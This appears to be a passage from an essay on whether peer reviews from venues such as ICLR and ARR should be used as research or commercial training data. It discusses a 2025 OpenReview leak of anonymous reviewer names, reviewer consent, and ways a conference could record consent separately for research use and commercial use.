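ARR leaves out reviewers' names unless the reviewers ask for credit, and ICLR hides its reviewers' names from the public. In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview let people look up the names of anonymous authors, reviewers and area chairs, including those of ICLR 2026. ICLR's organisers moved papers to new area chairs, reset the reviews, and warned that anyone who used or shared the leaked names would face penalties.

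These measures protected the conference's decisions as far as possible, but people who had seen the leaked names could still remember them. Public reviews have stable web addresses, and researchers copy them into datasets in bulk. Anyone who kept the leaked names could match them to those copies years later, and the people who compiled the datasets couldn't prevent this. A junior researcher who bluntly criticised a senior colleague's paper has more to fear from being identified than from a model learning to write blunt reviews.

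The leak also shows a limit of consent, since reviewers who agree to donate anonymous text rely on the security of a system they can't inspect. A scheme could reduce the risk by storing names separately from reviews and deleting the link between them after the conference, but it then couldn't honour later requests to withdraw.

### Should open reviews be a shared research resource?

Dycke and colleagues argue that making reviews available would let researchers measure bias and inconsistency in a process that decides careers, and build tools to help junior reviewers, whom growing conferences increasingly need. Open data also lets outsiders check claims about critic models. Anyone can repeat an experiment that used ICLR's public reviews, but outsiders can't examine the internal records that Google and Atlassian can train on.

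Some reviewers will object that they volunteered to help a conference, not to supply a company with free training data for a product that might replace them. A licence that allows commercial use resolves only the legal part of this objection. Researchers whose papers were rejected worry instead that a review can reveal an unpublished idea before they can develop it. ARR's two-year delay is a reasonable response to that concern. The concern is weaker at ICLR, where rejected papers and their reviews are normally public already, so training on them discloses nothing further.

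Knowing about the training might also change how people review. A reviewer who expects a model to learn from every sentence may write more carefully, or may avoid saying anything that would embarrass them if their name came out. It's hard to know which would be more common. ICLR's reviews have been public for years, so a conference that introduced donation could compare them with its own reviews from before and after the change.

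The case for using reviews that are already public seems strong for research on peer review, provided researchers don't try to identify anyone. It is weaker for commercial training, where the benefit goes mostly to the company and the reviewers had no real chance to refuse. For new reviews, a conference could use the submission form to ask reviewers separately whether they consent to research use and to commercial use. It could then publish how many said yes to each, along with the average scores of the reviews it had to leave out.
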